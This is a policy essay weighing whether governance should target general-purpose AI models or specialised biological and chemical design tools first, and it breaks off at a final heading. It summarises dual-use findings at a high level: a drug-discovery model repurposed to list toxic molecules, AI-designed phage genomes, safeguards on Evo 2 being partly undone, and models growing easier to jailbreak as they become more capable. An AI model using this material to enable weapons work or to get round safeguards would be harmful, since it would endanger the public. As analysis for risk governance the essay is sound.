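# General-purpose and domain-specific dangerous AI capabilities: which should governance put first?

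## What makes an AI capability general or domain-specific

A dangerous AI capability is an ability that could cause or materially enable large-scale harm, either because somebody misuses the AI or because the AI acts harmfully by itself. Some of these abilities belong to specialised models, often called narrow or domain-specific, which developers build for one domain or task, such as predicting the shape of a protein. Others belong to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, which perform a wide range of distinct tasks that nobody built them for separately. Researchers and officials disagree about which kind should face stricter controls. The disagreement is largely about which to control first, because nobody has the means to control everything at once.

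A regulator with a few dozen technical staff and enough political support for one demanding set of rules has to choose a regulatory target, the thing a rule attaches to: a model, a developer, an agent, a use, a dataset or a physical material. To regulate large models, it might set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation (counted in operations, or FLOP) above which the rule applies. It might prefer a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which a developer must adopt stronger safeguards. Instead of regulating models, it could use a bottleneck control, a safeguard at a step that any harmful project must pass, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. Staff who spend the year on one of these are not available for the others.

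Poorly defined targets waste governance effort. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (first posted in 2019, revised in 2021 or later), Schuett lists requirements for legal definitions, including that they be neither over-inclusive, catching cases that need no regulation, nor under-inclusive, missing cases that do. He argues that "artificial intelligence" fails both requirements. The term covers game-playing programs that need no oversight, while a definition that requires a system to achieve its goals would exclude a self-driving car that cannot reliably spot pedestrians. He recommends naming whatever causes the risk, whether a technical approach, an application or a capability. "General-purpose" and "specialised" are more precise terms than "AI", but they can also be over-inclusive or under-inclusive.

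### Models, systems and agents

A model is a program that turns inputs into outputs such as predictions or text, and nearly all current models learned to do so from data. A system is one or more models plus the parts that make them usable. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access.

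An AI agent is a model joined to tools and memory so that it can carry out many steps towards a goal without needing approval for each one. Engineers call the software that joins them scaffolding. A research agent is an AI agent that does scientific or engineering research. It plans, writes code, runs tools or experiments, and revises its plan when the results come in. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) highlights that agents, unlike earlier generative models, act and directly affect the systems they connect to. For example, the right scaffolding lets a model log in to a server, which it cannot do if it only returns text.

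The usual measure of danger from misuse is uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise have. In a hypothetical study, 30 of 100 novices complete a laboratory task with a chatbot's help, and 20 of 100 similar novices complete it with only the internet. The uplift is 10 percentage points, so reporting only the 30% would overstate the chatbot's contribution. Uplift also depends on who uses the system, since a tool that helps novices a great deal may not help experts at all.

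Uplift applies less well when an agent does the work, because there is no person whose performance it could improve. It applies least well to loss of control, where AI systems act against their operators' intentions and cannot readily be stopped or corrected. The relevant ability in that case is what the agent can do by itself.

### Breadth, skill and autonomy

Words like "advanced" and "powerful" combine three properties that can vary separately. Breadth is the range of tasks a system can do, skill is how well it does them, and autonomy is how far it acts without step-by-step direction.

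AGI normally stands for artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks. In his essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) uses the letters to mean high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, where intelligence is competence at cognitive tasks. He argues that both the transformative power and the risk come from combining all three, and he urges governments to stop the development of systems that do so. Plenty of existing software has one or two of the properties. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the earlier edition of the research agenda by Casper's group, uses the same three-way diagram and gives everyday examples such as a robotic lawn mower, which has autonomy but little of the other two properties. It also includes a protein-folding system, which has high intelligence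 in its one domain but lacks autonomy and generality.

The 2025 agenda also concludes that developers could limit each property separately, by training systems that lack agency, narrowing a system's range to exclude risky knowledge, or capping its competence within a domain. Whether narrowing the range works depends on separability, the degree to which a model can lack or lose a dangerous skill and still keep its general ability.

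A finer-grained scheme comes from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. They grade agents from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy is an agent's power to affect its surroundings, and they derive it from two things: how much control the agent has, and whether it works in a simulation, through human intermediaries or directly in the physical world. An agent with slight influence over physical objects gets the same efficacy grade as one with moderate influence that has to work through people. Goal complexity runs from pursuing one simple aim up to balancing many subgoals, and at the top, to generating new goals. Their grades for four systems look like this:

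| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

These systems are old by now and the grades are two researchers' judgements, so the exact numbers shouldn't carry much weight. The grades still suggest that autonomy and generality can vary separately. The car is the most autonomous of the four systems but is less general than a chatbot that acts only when prompted. AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy grade, but their generality grades differ by two steps.

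Unlike Aguirre's account, this scheme has no separate scale for skill. AlphaGo played Go better than any person, but its row doesn't show that. The omission is harmless for most consumer products but serious for dangerous capabilities, because a model that knows virology like a first-year student poses a different problem from one that knows it like a leading virologist, even if both are equally broad and equally passive. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do discuss a taxonomy by Morris and colleagues (2024) that grades breadth and performance separately, with performance compared to skilled adults. It can therefore describe AlphaGo as both narrow and in the 99th percentile or above.

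Aguirre's triad also leaves out what a system is connected to. Two equally capable agents would look identical under it even if one worked in a sealed simulation and the other controlled laboratory robots. It seems best to keep breadth, skill and autonomy as the three main properties and to treat efficacy as a fact about deployment, meaning the tools and surroundings someone has given the system. The separation is imperfect because autonomy also depends partly on what the operator permits.

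### The floor and the ceiling

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) shaped much of the debate over which kind of AI to control first. It divides the AI tools that might help someone make a biological weapon into two classes: large language models, which learn from text, and biological design tools, which learn from biological data and help scientists design proteins or other biological agents. The broader term now is biological AI models, which are specialised models trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences.

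Sandbrink argued that language models would mainly lower barriers for people who could not otherwise do much harm. They make existing knowledge more accessible by explaining technical subjects, helping with planning and troubleshooting laboratory work, and they may eventually carry out research with little human input. Design tools, he argued, mostly serve people who are already sophisticated, and could help them create pathogens substantially worse than any known today. The common shorthand is that language models raise the floor, letting less skilled people do what experts already can, and design tools raise the ceiling, letting experts do what nobody could before. Sandbrink himself used the word "ceiling", but wrote of lowering barriers rather than raising the floor.

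Measuring uplift requires different trials for novices and experts. A trial that recruits only novices can detect whether a tool makes them more capable, but not whether it helps experts exceed the existing state of the art. Testing for that would require giving the tool to experts, which is harder to set up and, in this field, hazardous to run to completion.

Sandbrink used historical examples to support the language-model half of his case. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had a virologist with a doctorate but failed to produce working biological weapons. Sandbrink suggested that this was in part because the cult had gaps in understanding and technique that a capable AI assistant might have filled. The Soviet and Iraqi state programmes struggled to coordinate large teams in secret, and software that does the work of many scientists would make that easier. These are conjectures, and Sandbrink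 called the risks "still largely speculative". He left open how far a chatbot improves on an internet search and how much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people cannot easily put into words.

On the three properties, his two classes differ mainly in breadth and in where their skill lies. He gave autonomy no class of its own and listed autonomous research as a later stage of language models. That was reasonable in 2023, but it means his "language model" class covers both a chatbot that answers a question and an agent that runs a research project. He also expected the line between the classes to blur. Language models would let people operate design tools in plain language, and after further training on biological data they might become the most powerful design tools themselves, at which point a single system could raise both the floor and the ceiling.

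### Five test systems

Five systems are enough to show where the terms "general" and "domain-specific" apply clearly and where they don't. AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules, including how they fit together. Evo 2 is a genome model that its makers use to analyse and design DNA. The other three are a general chat model without tools, a frontier research agent, and a general-purpose model that its developer has tuned for cyber security.

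*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for sorting AI systems into tiers of access, includes a scale for autonomy. At level 0, a system only responds to direct prompts. At level 1, it uses tools within a single turn and a human confirms. At level 2, it carries out multi-step plans with human checkpoints, and at level 3, it operates for long periods with delegated authority over outside actions. At level 4, it can acquire resources, create sub-agents or change its own deployment. The placements below are approximate.

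| System | Breadth | Skill | Autonomy (0–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | Low: the structure of biological molecules | Very high in its field, none outside | 0 |
| Evo 2 | Low to moderate: many tasks, all on genetic sequences | High for some sequence tasks, none outside | 0 |
| General chat model, no tools | High | High but uneven | 0 |
| Frontier research agent | High | High but uneven | 2 to 4, depending on permissions |
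| General model tuned for cyber security | High | Highest in cyber security | 0 to 4, depending on deployment |

The placements depend on the scale. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who adapted their levels from those for self-driving cars, give ChatGPT-3.5 a 2 for autonomy, but it would get a 0 on the scale used here. A law that named a level of autonomy without specifying the scale would be close to useless.

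AlphaFold 3 and the research agent are the easy cases, near opposite corners, and people often argue publicly as if every system resembled one or the other. Comparing the research agent with the chat model is more instructive, because the two may contain the same model. If so, they differ almost entirely in scaffolding and permissions. The agent is also likely to be slightly more skilled, since it can run its own code and catch mistakes that the chat model would miss.

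The cyber-tuned model is hard to classify for a different reason. Bengio and colleagues describe fine-tuning as further training on a particular dataset to improve a model's performance in that domain, and give a large set of radiological images as an example. This adds skill in one domain but doesn't usually make the model narrow, so a system sold as a security specialist can probably still draft a contract or explain an enzyme. The model is specialised in its purpose but probably not in its abilities, so a regulator who exempts specialised models should say which sense applies.

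### When a biological model counts as general-purpose

Careful writers disagree more sharply about models like Evo 2 and AlphaFold 3, which some class as general-purpose and others as domain-specific. Bengio and colleagues define general-purpose AI as AI that can handle many kinds of task and is not "specialised for one specific function or domain". Their examples include language models and image generators, but also predictors of diverse classes of biomolecular structures, among them AlphaFold 3 and Evo 2. They include these predictors because the models are adaptable. People can use models that learned to predict protein structure to predict how proteins interact, find where small molecules bind, and design certain short ring-shaped proteins.

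The same document's glossary describes AI-enabled biological and chemical tools as specialised models. Aguirre classifies AlphaFold as narrow AI but, a little surprisingly, classifies MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays games, as general-purpose AI.

The conflict comes from the phrase "function or domain". AlphaFold 3 serves more than one function but only one domain, so on a strict reading it meets only half of the definition. There is a decent argument for counting such models as general anyway. General-purpose models worry people partly because a developer cannot list their uses in advance, and the same is true, on a smaller scale, of a genome model such as Evo 2, which any laboratory can adapt. But all of those uses fall within one science. A team of biologists could plausibly assess most of what Evo 2 can do, whereas no single team could do that for a frontier chat model, and Evo 2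 cannot write a phishing email or organise a purchase. The specialised label therefore seems more useful for deciding what to control first.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat generality as a matter of degree, which leaves the distinction largely usable. On their scale, a system at G.1 masters a single task, one at G.2 masters a set of closely related tasks with a common structure, and one at G.3 works across domains that require different cognitive abilities. Both biological models would be at about G.2, above AlphaGo and below every modern chatbot. Whether Evo 2 counts as general-purpose then depends on where a particular rule should set its threshold, and the right threshold may differ between a rule about testing and a rule about access.

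A regulator can still infer little about a system's danger from its position on that scale. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey of laws and policies, by contrast treats two risks, loss of control and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, as inherent to advanced general-purpose AI and absent from narrow systems. The survey uses this distinction to sort legal texts and does not present it as an experimental finding. The distinction seems right for loss of control, which is hard to imagine from a structure predictor that sits idle until a scientist runs it, but not for help with weapons, because Sandbrink's concern about the ceiling is that a narrow biological tool could provide it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of forecasting methods, likewise warns that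 dangerous capabilities may arrive before AGI, however defined, in areas such as biological research and cyber security. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* goes further and would put a system specialised for a high-consequence domain in a stricter tier than a general-purpose system of equal capability.

The survey's rule goes wrong because it makes two different risks depend on breadth. Weapons uplift depends mainly on skill in particular fields, which a system can have with or without breadth. Loss of control depends much more on autonomy. Breadth probably makes it worse, since an agent that knows many fields has more ways around an obstacle, but a broad model that only answers questions is still far from acting against anybody's wishes. Generality and autonomy are therefore separate properties, and autonomy can change much faster. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that an agent's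 profile shifts when developers add tools or memory, even if the underlying model stays the same. A regulator could classify a chat model correctly in January and find in June that customers have built research agents on it, which would make its entry for autonomy wrong even though its entry for breadth was still accurate.

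## How specialised scientific models can be dangerous on their own

If a narrow biological tool could help an expert make something worse than anything in nature, governments have a reason to regulate such tools at some point. The claim that they should regulate them first, ahead of general-purpose models, needs a longer argument. It goes roughly like this:

1. A model can have a seriously harmful skill without general intelligence.
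2. Models with such skills are cheap to train.
3. Developers release many of them openly.
4. Few of them carry safeguards against misuse.
5. Rules written for large general-purpose models therefore miss them.

If all these premises are right, the danger from specialised models is less guarded against than the danger from general-purpose ones, and a regulator should probably start with them. There is some evidence for each premise. The one about cost needs the most qualification, because training can be a tiny part of what it takes to make a biological model good.

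### What biological models take in and put out

Biologists write DNA with four letters and proteins with twenty, so a model can learn from genes and proteins much as a chatbot learns from sentences. It picks up which patterns tend to occur together, and some of those patterns reflect what a molecule does in a cell.

A predictive model takes a sequence and returns a structure or a score, while a generative model takes a requirement and returns a new sequence or molecule. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, an inventory of 1,196 models released since September 2024, gives typical examples. In protein engineering, a user might supply a target site and get back a protein sequence that should bind to it. In small-molecule design, the user supplies a target protein and gets back a candidate drug. These two categories make up nearly half of the inventory. Models that predict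 from a virus's sequence how easily it spreads or whether it resists drugs are a smaller category but matter more for biosecurity. Researchers can also pair a generative model with a predictive one, so that the first proposes candidates and the second ranks them.

In every case the model's output is information, which someone still has to turn into DNA or a chemical and test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) treats the steps as distinct achievements. They run from predicting a structure, through improving an existing sequence, designing a working protein, generating a whole genome and building a viable organism from it, to making an organism with hazardous properties. A model that does well at one step may be no use at the next.

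### Harmful skills without general intelligence

*AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, an essay from the AI news outlet Transformer, argues that narrow expertise in a dangerous field is enough to cause a disaster. A malicious expert who wanted to create a new biological weapon would need a model with powerful biological abilities, but the model wouldn't have to be capable in any other field. The essay concedes that loss of control does depend on AGI.

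The essay mainly argues, though, against treating AI risk as something that begins with AGI. It gives good reasons to expect danger before AGI, but a regulator needs a stronger claim here, because the first dangerous system could still be a chatbot with one unusually strong skill. One of the essay's examples is the extreme flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that falls well short of AGI.

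A better example comes from chemistry. In 2022 Urbina and colleagues took a generative model built for drug discovery, which normally steers away from toxic molecules, and set it to look for toxic ones. Chan and colleagues recount that it listed tens of thousands of candidates within hours. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) reports that these included known nerve agents and new compounds that the software predicted to be equally toxic. The model could do little except propose molecules, so it is a fair example of a harmful skill without general intelligence.

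It is less clear how much harm it could have done, because the toxicity was only predicted. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues describe the design of more toxic molecules as something researchers have explored computationally. A list of candidates also leaves most of the work undone, including working out how to make a compound and checking whether the prediction was right. The lack of laboratory confirmation isn't very reassuring in itself, because laws and treaties make it hard for researchers to check whether AI-designed toxins work, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes.

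Toxic chemicals also don't spread from person to person. Pannu and colleagues recommend that evaluators start with abilities that could help cause a pandemic, because they consider harm from toxins and non-transmissible pathogens self-limiting. By that standard, the danger shown by the 2022 experiment is less serious than the danger of a pandemic.

### The phage genomes

Work on viruses is closer to the danger that Pannu and colleagues put first. In 2025 a Stanford team used the genome models Evo and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for phages, viruses that infect bacteria. The team based its designs on ΦX174, a small known phage, and 16 of the designs produced working viruses. A bioengineer writing in the defence and strategy outlet War on the Rocks puts the success rate at about 5%, which implies roughly 300 attempts. This was a much greater achievement than listing molecules, because the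 resulting viruses could replicate.

Designing these phages is probably still a long way from designing a new human virus. Every phage that worked was at least 92% identical to an existing virus. Single proteins can differ far more from known ones and still work. Chan and colleagues mention a working fluorescent protein, generated with the protein model ESM3, that shares only 58% of its sequence with its closest known relative. Genomes seem to tolerate less change, probably because so many parts have to work together. Chan and colleagues also cite evidence that Evo 2 reproduces the long-range organisation of real genomes poorly.

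A dangerous human virus would also be harder to test than a phage. A team can check whether a phage replicates by growing it with bacteria, but a dangerous human virus would have to replicate in people, spread between them and get past their immunity, and no simple laboratory test could confirm all of that.

So the phage work supports the fairly narrow conclusion that specialised models can help skilled scientists design a working variant of a simple, known virus. As of September 2026, Chan and colleagues knew of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that then worked in the laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that some models can generate designs for pathogens more harmful than their natural equivalents, but turning a design into a pathogen takes several more steps. Pannu and colleagues listed examples of dangerous biological abilities that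 AI might provide, and judged that researchers had fully realised and validated only one of them, generating viral variants that evade immunity.

That exception matters because it concerns changes to known viruses. A variant could be 92% identical to an existing virus and still be dangerous if the existing virus is. Success rates can also rise quickly. For designing proteins that bind to a target, the War on the Rocks article gives a state-of-the-art success rate of one in a thousand in 2022, and a rate of about half in 2025. The author expects genome design to improve in a similar way, but is extrapolating from an easier problem. The spring 2026 horizon scan from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, described recent progress in biological tools as "steady, incremental".

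### Open release and missing safeguards

In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Halstead observed that nobody had published a risk assessment of these tools. He recommended that governments begin by reviewing the scientific literature for evidence of dangerous abilities. In 2025, the research institute RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience partly filled this gap with their Global Risk Index for AI-Enabled Biological Tools.

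Its researchers found more than 1,100 publicly available tools from 76 countries and shortlisted 57 of the most capable. They rated 13 of these red, meaning a high priority for reducing risk, and 15 amber, meaning each needs its own review. Of the tools they classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open source, which works out at eight of the 13 red ones. Anybody can download, change and privately run these open-source tools.

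These figures are useful but easy to overinterpret. The 57 tools were selected from the most advanced, so the results do not imply that nearly a quarter of all biological tools are dangerous. The Index also factors in accessibility, which makes an open tool more likely to be rated red. Chan and colleagues report that the analysis found no correlation between dangerous abilities and openness, which is arguably more telling because it suggests that developers were not holding back their riskier tools. The ratings also date quickly. RAND is now building a continuously updated successor, the *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, partly because existing assessments are mostly static.

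Estimates of how open the field is depend on which tools are counted. Halstead wrote that the vast majority of cutting-edge biological tools were open source, whereas Epoch AI found that only about 23% of the models it counted have open weights. Weights are the numbers a model has learned, and anyone who has them can run the model without training it again. Part of the gap arises because Halstead was describing leading tools, while Epoch AI also counted hundreds of obscure ones. About 58% of the models Epoch AI counted come with the code needed to run them, and 46% come with their training data. For a small model, code and data may be nearly as useful as weights, since a competent group could train its own copy.

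Epoch AI found documented pre-release risk assessments for only 2.5% of the 1,196 models in the inventory, and tests for dangerous abilities for 2.3%. Frontier language models account for most of these, so only about a dozen other models have a documented risk assessment. Likewise, 95% of the frontier language models have some safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the rest, or about 17 models. The true number may be a little higher, because language models did most of the annotation and people manually checked the entries that reported safeguards, which would catch false positives but not safeguards the annotation had missed.

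Villalobos and Atanasov reported a similar result from an earlier Epoch AI count in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, finding safeguards on fewer than 3% of more than 360 models. They added that the most capable models, such as AlphaFold 3 and ESM3, tended to have more safeguards.

The share of high-risk tools with safeguards would be a much better guide for regulators than the share of all tools, because most biological tools, in Halstead's judgement, present limited risks. A model that helps chemists choose between two painkillers, for example, may not need a biosecurity safeguard at all.

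Halstead also gives a reason why low rates of testing are partly defensible. Chatbot testers usually check whether the system will give a novice dangerous information that experts already have, whereas testers of a biological tool may have to check whether it can produce dangerous information that nobody has. Confirming the result could mean making and studying a potentially deadly virus. More than 100 researchers, many of them academic developers of these tools, have signed a voluntary commitment to evaluate their systems before release, but that commitment is hard to keep if the obvious test is hazardous. The literature reviews Halstead suggests avoid the hazard but would miss anything that has not been published.

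Some of the existing safeguards are also weak. The developers of Evo 2 excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data, but later studies found that outsiders could partly restore the missing ability. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black still think the risk from Evo 2 is probably low, because other public models already outperform it on relevant tasks. They worry that developers will release much stronger models with equally weak safeguards.

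### Cheap training and expensive data

Specialised models are cheap to train compared with frontier AI models. Moulange and colleagues put the cost of training RoseTTAFold, a popular protein-folding model, at about $10,000 in 2023. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2 cost around $1 million at 2021 prices.

| What the money bought | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Training RoseTTAFold | $10,000 at 2023 prices |
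| Training AlphaFold 2 | $1 million at 2021 prices, perhaps $50,000 on 2026 hardware |
| Training GPT-4, a general-purpose model | $63 million, as reported in 2023 |
| Building the Protein Data Bank, from which AlphaFold 2 learned | $12 billion |

Small teams can also build these models. Three graduate students at MIT built Boltz-1, an open-source model that matches the accuracy of AlphaFold 3, in four months. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs in biology cost millions of dollars. Even those use about a hundredth of the computation of a frontier training run.

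The last row of the table shows the main objection to the argument from cost. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures that scientists worked out over decades, cost about 12,000 times as much as AlphaFold 2's training run. AlphaFold 2 was cheap because others had already paid for the data. A group that wanted a model for a task with no such archive could not make up for the missing data by buying more chips. Epoch AI similarly infers from its inventory that progress in biological AI seems to depend more on the availability and quality of data than on computation, and that computation may matter even less for the abilities relevant to misuse.

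Pannu and colleagues point out that biologists have plenty of sequences and structures but much less functional data, meaning measurements of what a sequence does. A model can learn the patterns in viral genomes from sequences alone. To predict how well a virus spreads between people, it would presumably need many measurements of transmissibility, which are scarce and slow to make. Some of the relevant data is also not publicly available. Guerra, a RAND researcher quoted in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), pointed out that open data and tools, including those from universities, are more concerning than those of drug companies, which mostly keep theirs private.

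The other half of the objection is that AI-generated designs often fail, so somebody has to make and test them in a laboratory. The bioengineer in War on the Rocks describes cell culture as poorly automated and thinks that, for now, releasing an AI-designed virus would require a trained technician. Better models can reduce the number of rounds of laboratory work, though they don't eliminate it. With success rates like those now reported for binding proteins, a small team can make real progress at low cost.

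Supporters of putting specialised models first can reasonably reply that predicting the structure of almost any protein required a dataset as enormous as the Protein Data Bank, but a malicious group might want a model for a much narrower task. Righetti and colleagues quote Halstead's 2024 remark that models trained with little data and computation may still give significant uplift at "specific narrow tasks". The toxicity experiment fits this description, since Urbina and colleagues made only trivial changes to a drug-discovery model and did not need a new archive of poisons. Drug companies and research funders are also paying for new biological datasets for good medical reasons, and some of this data could have harmful uses.

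The strength of the reply depends on which tasks are narrow in this sense, and nobody seems to know which are. Righetti and colleagues think data may be a strong bottleneck overall, but they expect the effect to vary between problems in ways that are hard to predict. The evidence so far suggests that toxicity is one of the easier cases and that the traits that would enable a virus to cause a pandemic are among the harder ones. If so, the cost premise holds best for the less catastrophic harms.

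### Why rules for large models miss them

Most of the regulatory gap exists because specialised models take little compute to train. Rules for general-purpose models often rely on compute thresholds, which work fairly well for chatbots because more compute usually makes them more capable. Halstead expects compute to track risk much less closely in biological tools because they are so varied. NTI's *Risky Business*, a blog on biological risk, likewise warns that specialised tools could escape such thresholds and suggests that policymakers also consider the amount and kind of training data. Rules for large models therefore do seem to miss most specialised ones.

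The features that leave specialised models unguarded also make them hard to govern, so a regulator shouldn't necessarily start with them. A handful of companies build the leading chatbots, so an official can meet with all of them at once. Biological models come from many research groups, mostly at universities, in many countries, and Halstead notes that developers could move abroad to avoid strict rules. Many of those developers have no compliance staff and little money for security. New rules also can't recall a model's weights once they are public.

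The Global Risk Index offers a partial answer, because a regulator could begin with the 13 red tools and their successors instead of supervising more than 1,000 models. Even a small office could manage that list. Eight of the 13 are already fully open and can no longer be restricted, so the benefit would come mainly from identifying the next ones before release. That requires someone to recognise a dangerous tool in advance, and no measurement currently available for this is as convenient as computation.

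### Who can use these models

Like Sandbrink, Halstead expected biological models to serve mainly experts, because novices would lack the programming skill and scientific knowledge to use them. Moulange and colleagues expected misuse to come first from well-resourced and technically competent actors, such as state weapons programmes or people inside existing research facilities. According to Halstead, thousands of people can already create viruses from scratch without AI, so a model would help them work faster or produce a better design rather than give them a basic ability they lacked.

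Chan and colleagues suggest that a state programme might gain less from AI in relative terms than a less skilled group would, because it starts from a high level, but achieve more with what it gains, because it has specialist staff, private data and good equipment. The number of people who could use a dangerous design is uncertain but not tiny. The War on the Rocks article estimates that tens of thousands of workers have the hands-on skills to recover a virus in the laboratory. Very few of them are likely to want to cause harm, and the whole group is small compared with the hundreds of millions of people who can use a chatbot.

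This small group may grow. Developers are adding chat interfaces to biological and chemical design software, and AI agents can now operate some of these tools for users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little research on how much more accessible this makes the tools, and it is unclear whether novices or experts gain more.

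## Whether dangerous skills come with general ability

Supporters of prioritizing controls on general-purpose models argue that dangerous skills are a by-product of general progress. In their view, a model that gets better at coding, reading papers and planning also gets better at hacking and virology, even if nobody intended it. A regulator with one office for cyber skills and another for biology would therefore be tracking separate effects of a single cause, and would respond late when a dangerous skill emerged in a field that neither office covered.

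The argument combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is a forecast that more capable models will have more dangerous skills if developers do nothing to prevent it. The second is that a general model cannot lack a dangerous skill without being worse at everything else. The first could be true even if the second is false. In that case, general ability would be a useful warning sign, but regulators could still require developers to remove particular skills and would have a reason to keep examining fields one by one.

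### A general factor in test scores

The usual evidence for the forecast borrows from psychologists' work on human intelligence tests, which shows that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024) puts the average correlation between a wide range of human tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general intelligence" in psychology describes these correlations and not simply how many things a person can do. It therefore differs from breadth, because a group of models could all be broad even if skill at one task did not predict skill at another.

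To apply the method to AI, researchers treat models as the test-takers and benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) as the tests. Suppose five models have scores on three ordinary tests and a virology quiz with four answer choices per question. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Model | Maths | Coding | Law | General score | Virology quiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | 40 | −2.06 | 31 |
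| B | 40 | 50 | 30 | −1.20 | 28 |
| C | 50 | 40 | 50 | −0.40 | 45 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 70 | 1.61 | 58 |
| E | 70 | 70 | 60 | 2.06 | 66 |

The general score comes from the three ordinary tests only, and the calculation goes like this:

1. Rescale each ordinary test so that its scores have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, which stops a test with widely spread scores from dominating. Here that means subtracting 50 and dividing by about 14.
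2. Find the weighted sum of the rescaled tests on which the models differ most, keeping the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Statisticians call this the first principal component. Its weights here are 0.62 for maths, 0.57 for coding and 0.54 for law.
3. Work out that sum for each model. Model D's rescaled scores are 0.71, 0.71 and 1.41, so its general score is 0.62 × 0.71 + 0.57 × 0.71 + 0.54 × 1.41, or about 1.61.
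4. Work out the share of variance explained. The three rescaled tests have a total variance of 3 and the general scores have a variance of 2.54, so the first component explains 85%. With three unrelated tests it would explain a third.
5. Rank the models by general score and by quiz score, and correlate the two rankings. Only A and B swap places, so the rank correlation is 0.9.

Real benchmark data has a similar but weaker pattern. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explains about half of the variance. Its weights are all positive and fairly even. Among the twelve benchmarks with the largest weights, they range from 0.30 for a set of graduate-level science questions to 0.19 for the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark, so no single kind of test dominates the component. Most models have scores on only some of the benchmarks, and Epoch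 AI estimated the missing scores from similar cases, which may make the data look a little more uniform than it is.

In a separate comparison of pairs of benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median for benchmarks from different categories, such as maths and coding, was 0.68, not far below the 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category. These correlations are well above those for human tests, but they probably overstate how closely AI skills are related. Some of the benchmarks cover models released years apart, from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Epoch AI warns that two models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. A stricter check would use only models released within a few months of each other.

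### Tests of hazardous knowledge

Those are mostly tests of ordinary ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, correlated general scores with results on tests related to danger. They wanted to know whether the benchmarks that developers advertise as measures of safety track anything besides general ability. Their general score was the first principal component of results on twelve benchmarks. It explained 70.8% of the variance among 26 chat models and 78.3% among 27 base models, which are trained on text but not trained further to hold a conversation.

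Ren and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on harmless facts that somebody with dangerous knowledge would also tend to know. They scored every test so that higher meant safer, and the correlations between WMDP scores and the general capability score were −87.5% for biology, −81.1% for chemistry and −86.0% for cyber security. More capable models therefore tended to have more hazardous knowledge in all three fields. The amount of computation used in training predicted hazardous knowledge about as well as the general score did.

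Those are strong correlations. For comparison, pairs of ordinary capability benchmarks in the same study had an average correlation of 67.5%, although correlations with a composite score should be somewhat higher because it is a steadier measure than any single test. By contrast, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards) had a weak negative correlation with general ability, so more capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to trick.

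The study is now dated, since its strongest models included Llama 3 70B, which current models far outperform. It also depends on WMDP, an imperfect test of knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect skill at multiple-choice tests, which presumably also rises with general ability.

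More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, combines several biological benchmarks, including ones on troubleshooting laboratory work and writing code for laboratory machines, into a single index. Its *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes a clear rise in scores across successive generations of frontier models, although some newer models score below older ones from the same family because their developers have trained them to refuse risky questions. It also describes a relationship between models' cyber and biological scores.

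SecureBio infers from the relationship that biology will follow the path cyber has already taken. That seems broadly plausible, but almost every AI score has risen over the same years, so the relationship is little help in judging when, or how closely, biology will follow. SecureBio also notes that an AI system can carry out a cyber attack entirely by computer, whereas causing biological harm still requires laboratory work.

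### Claude Mythos Preview

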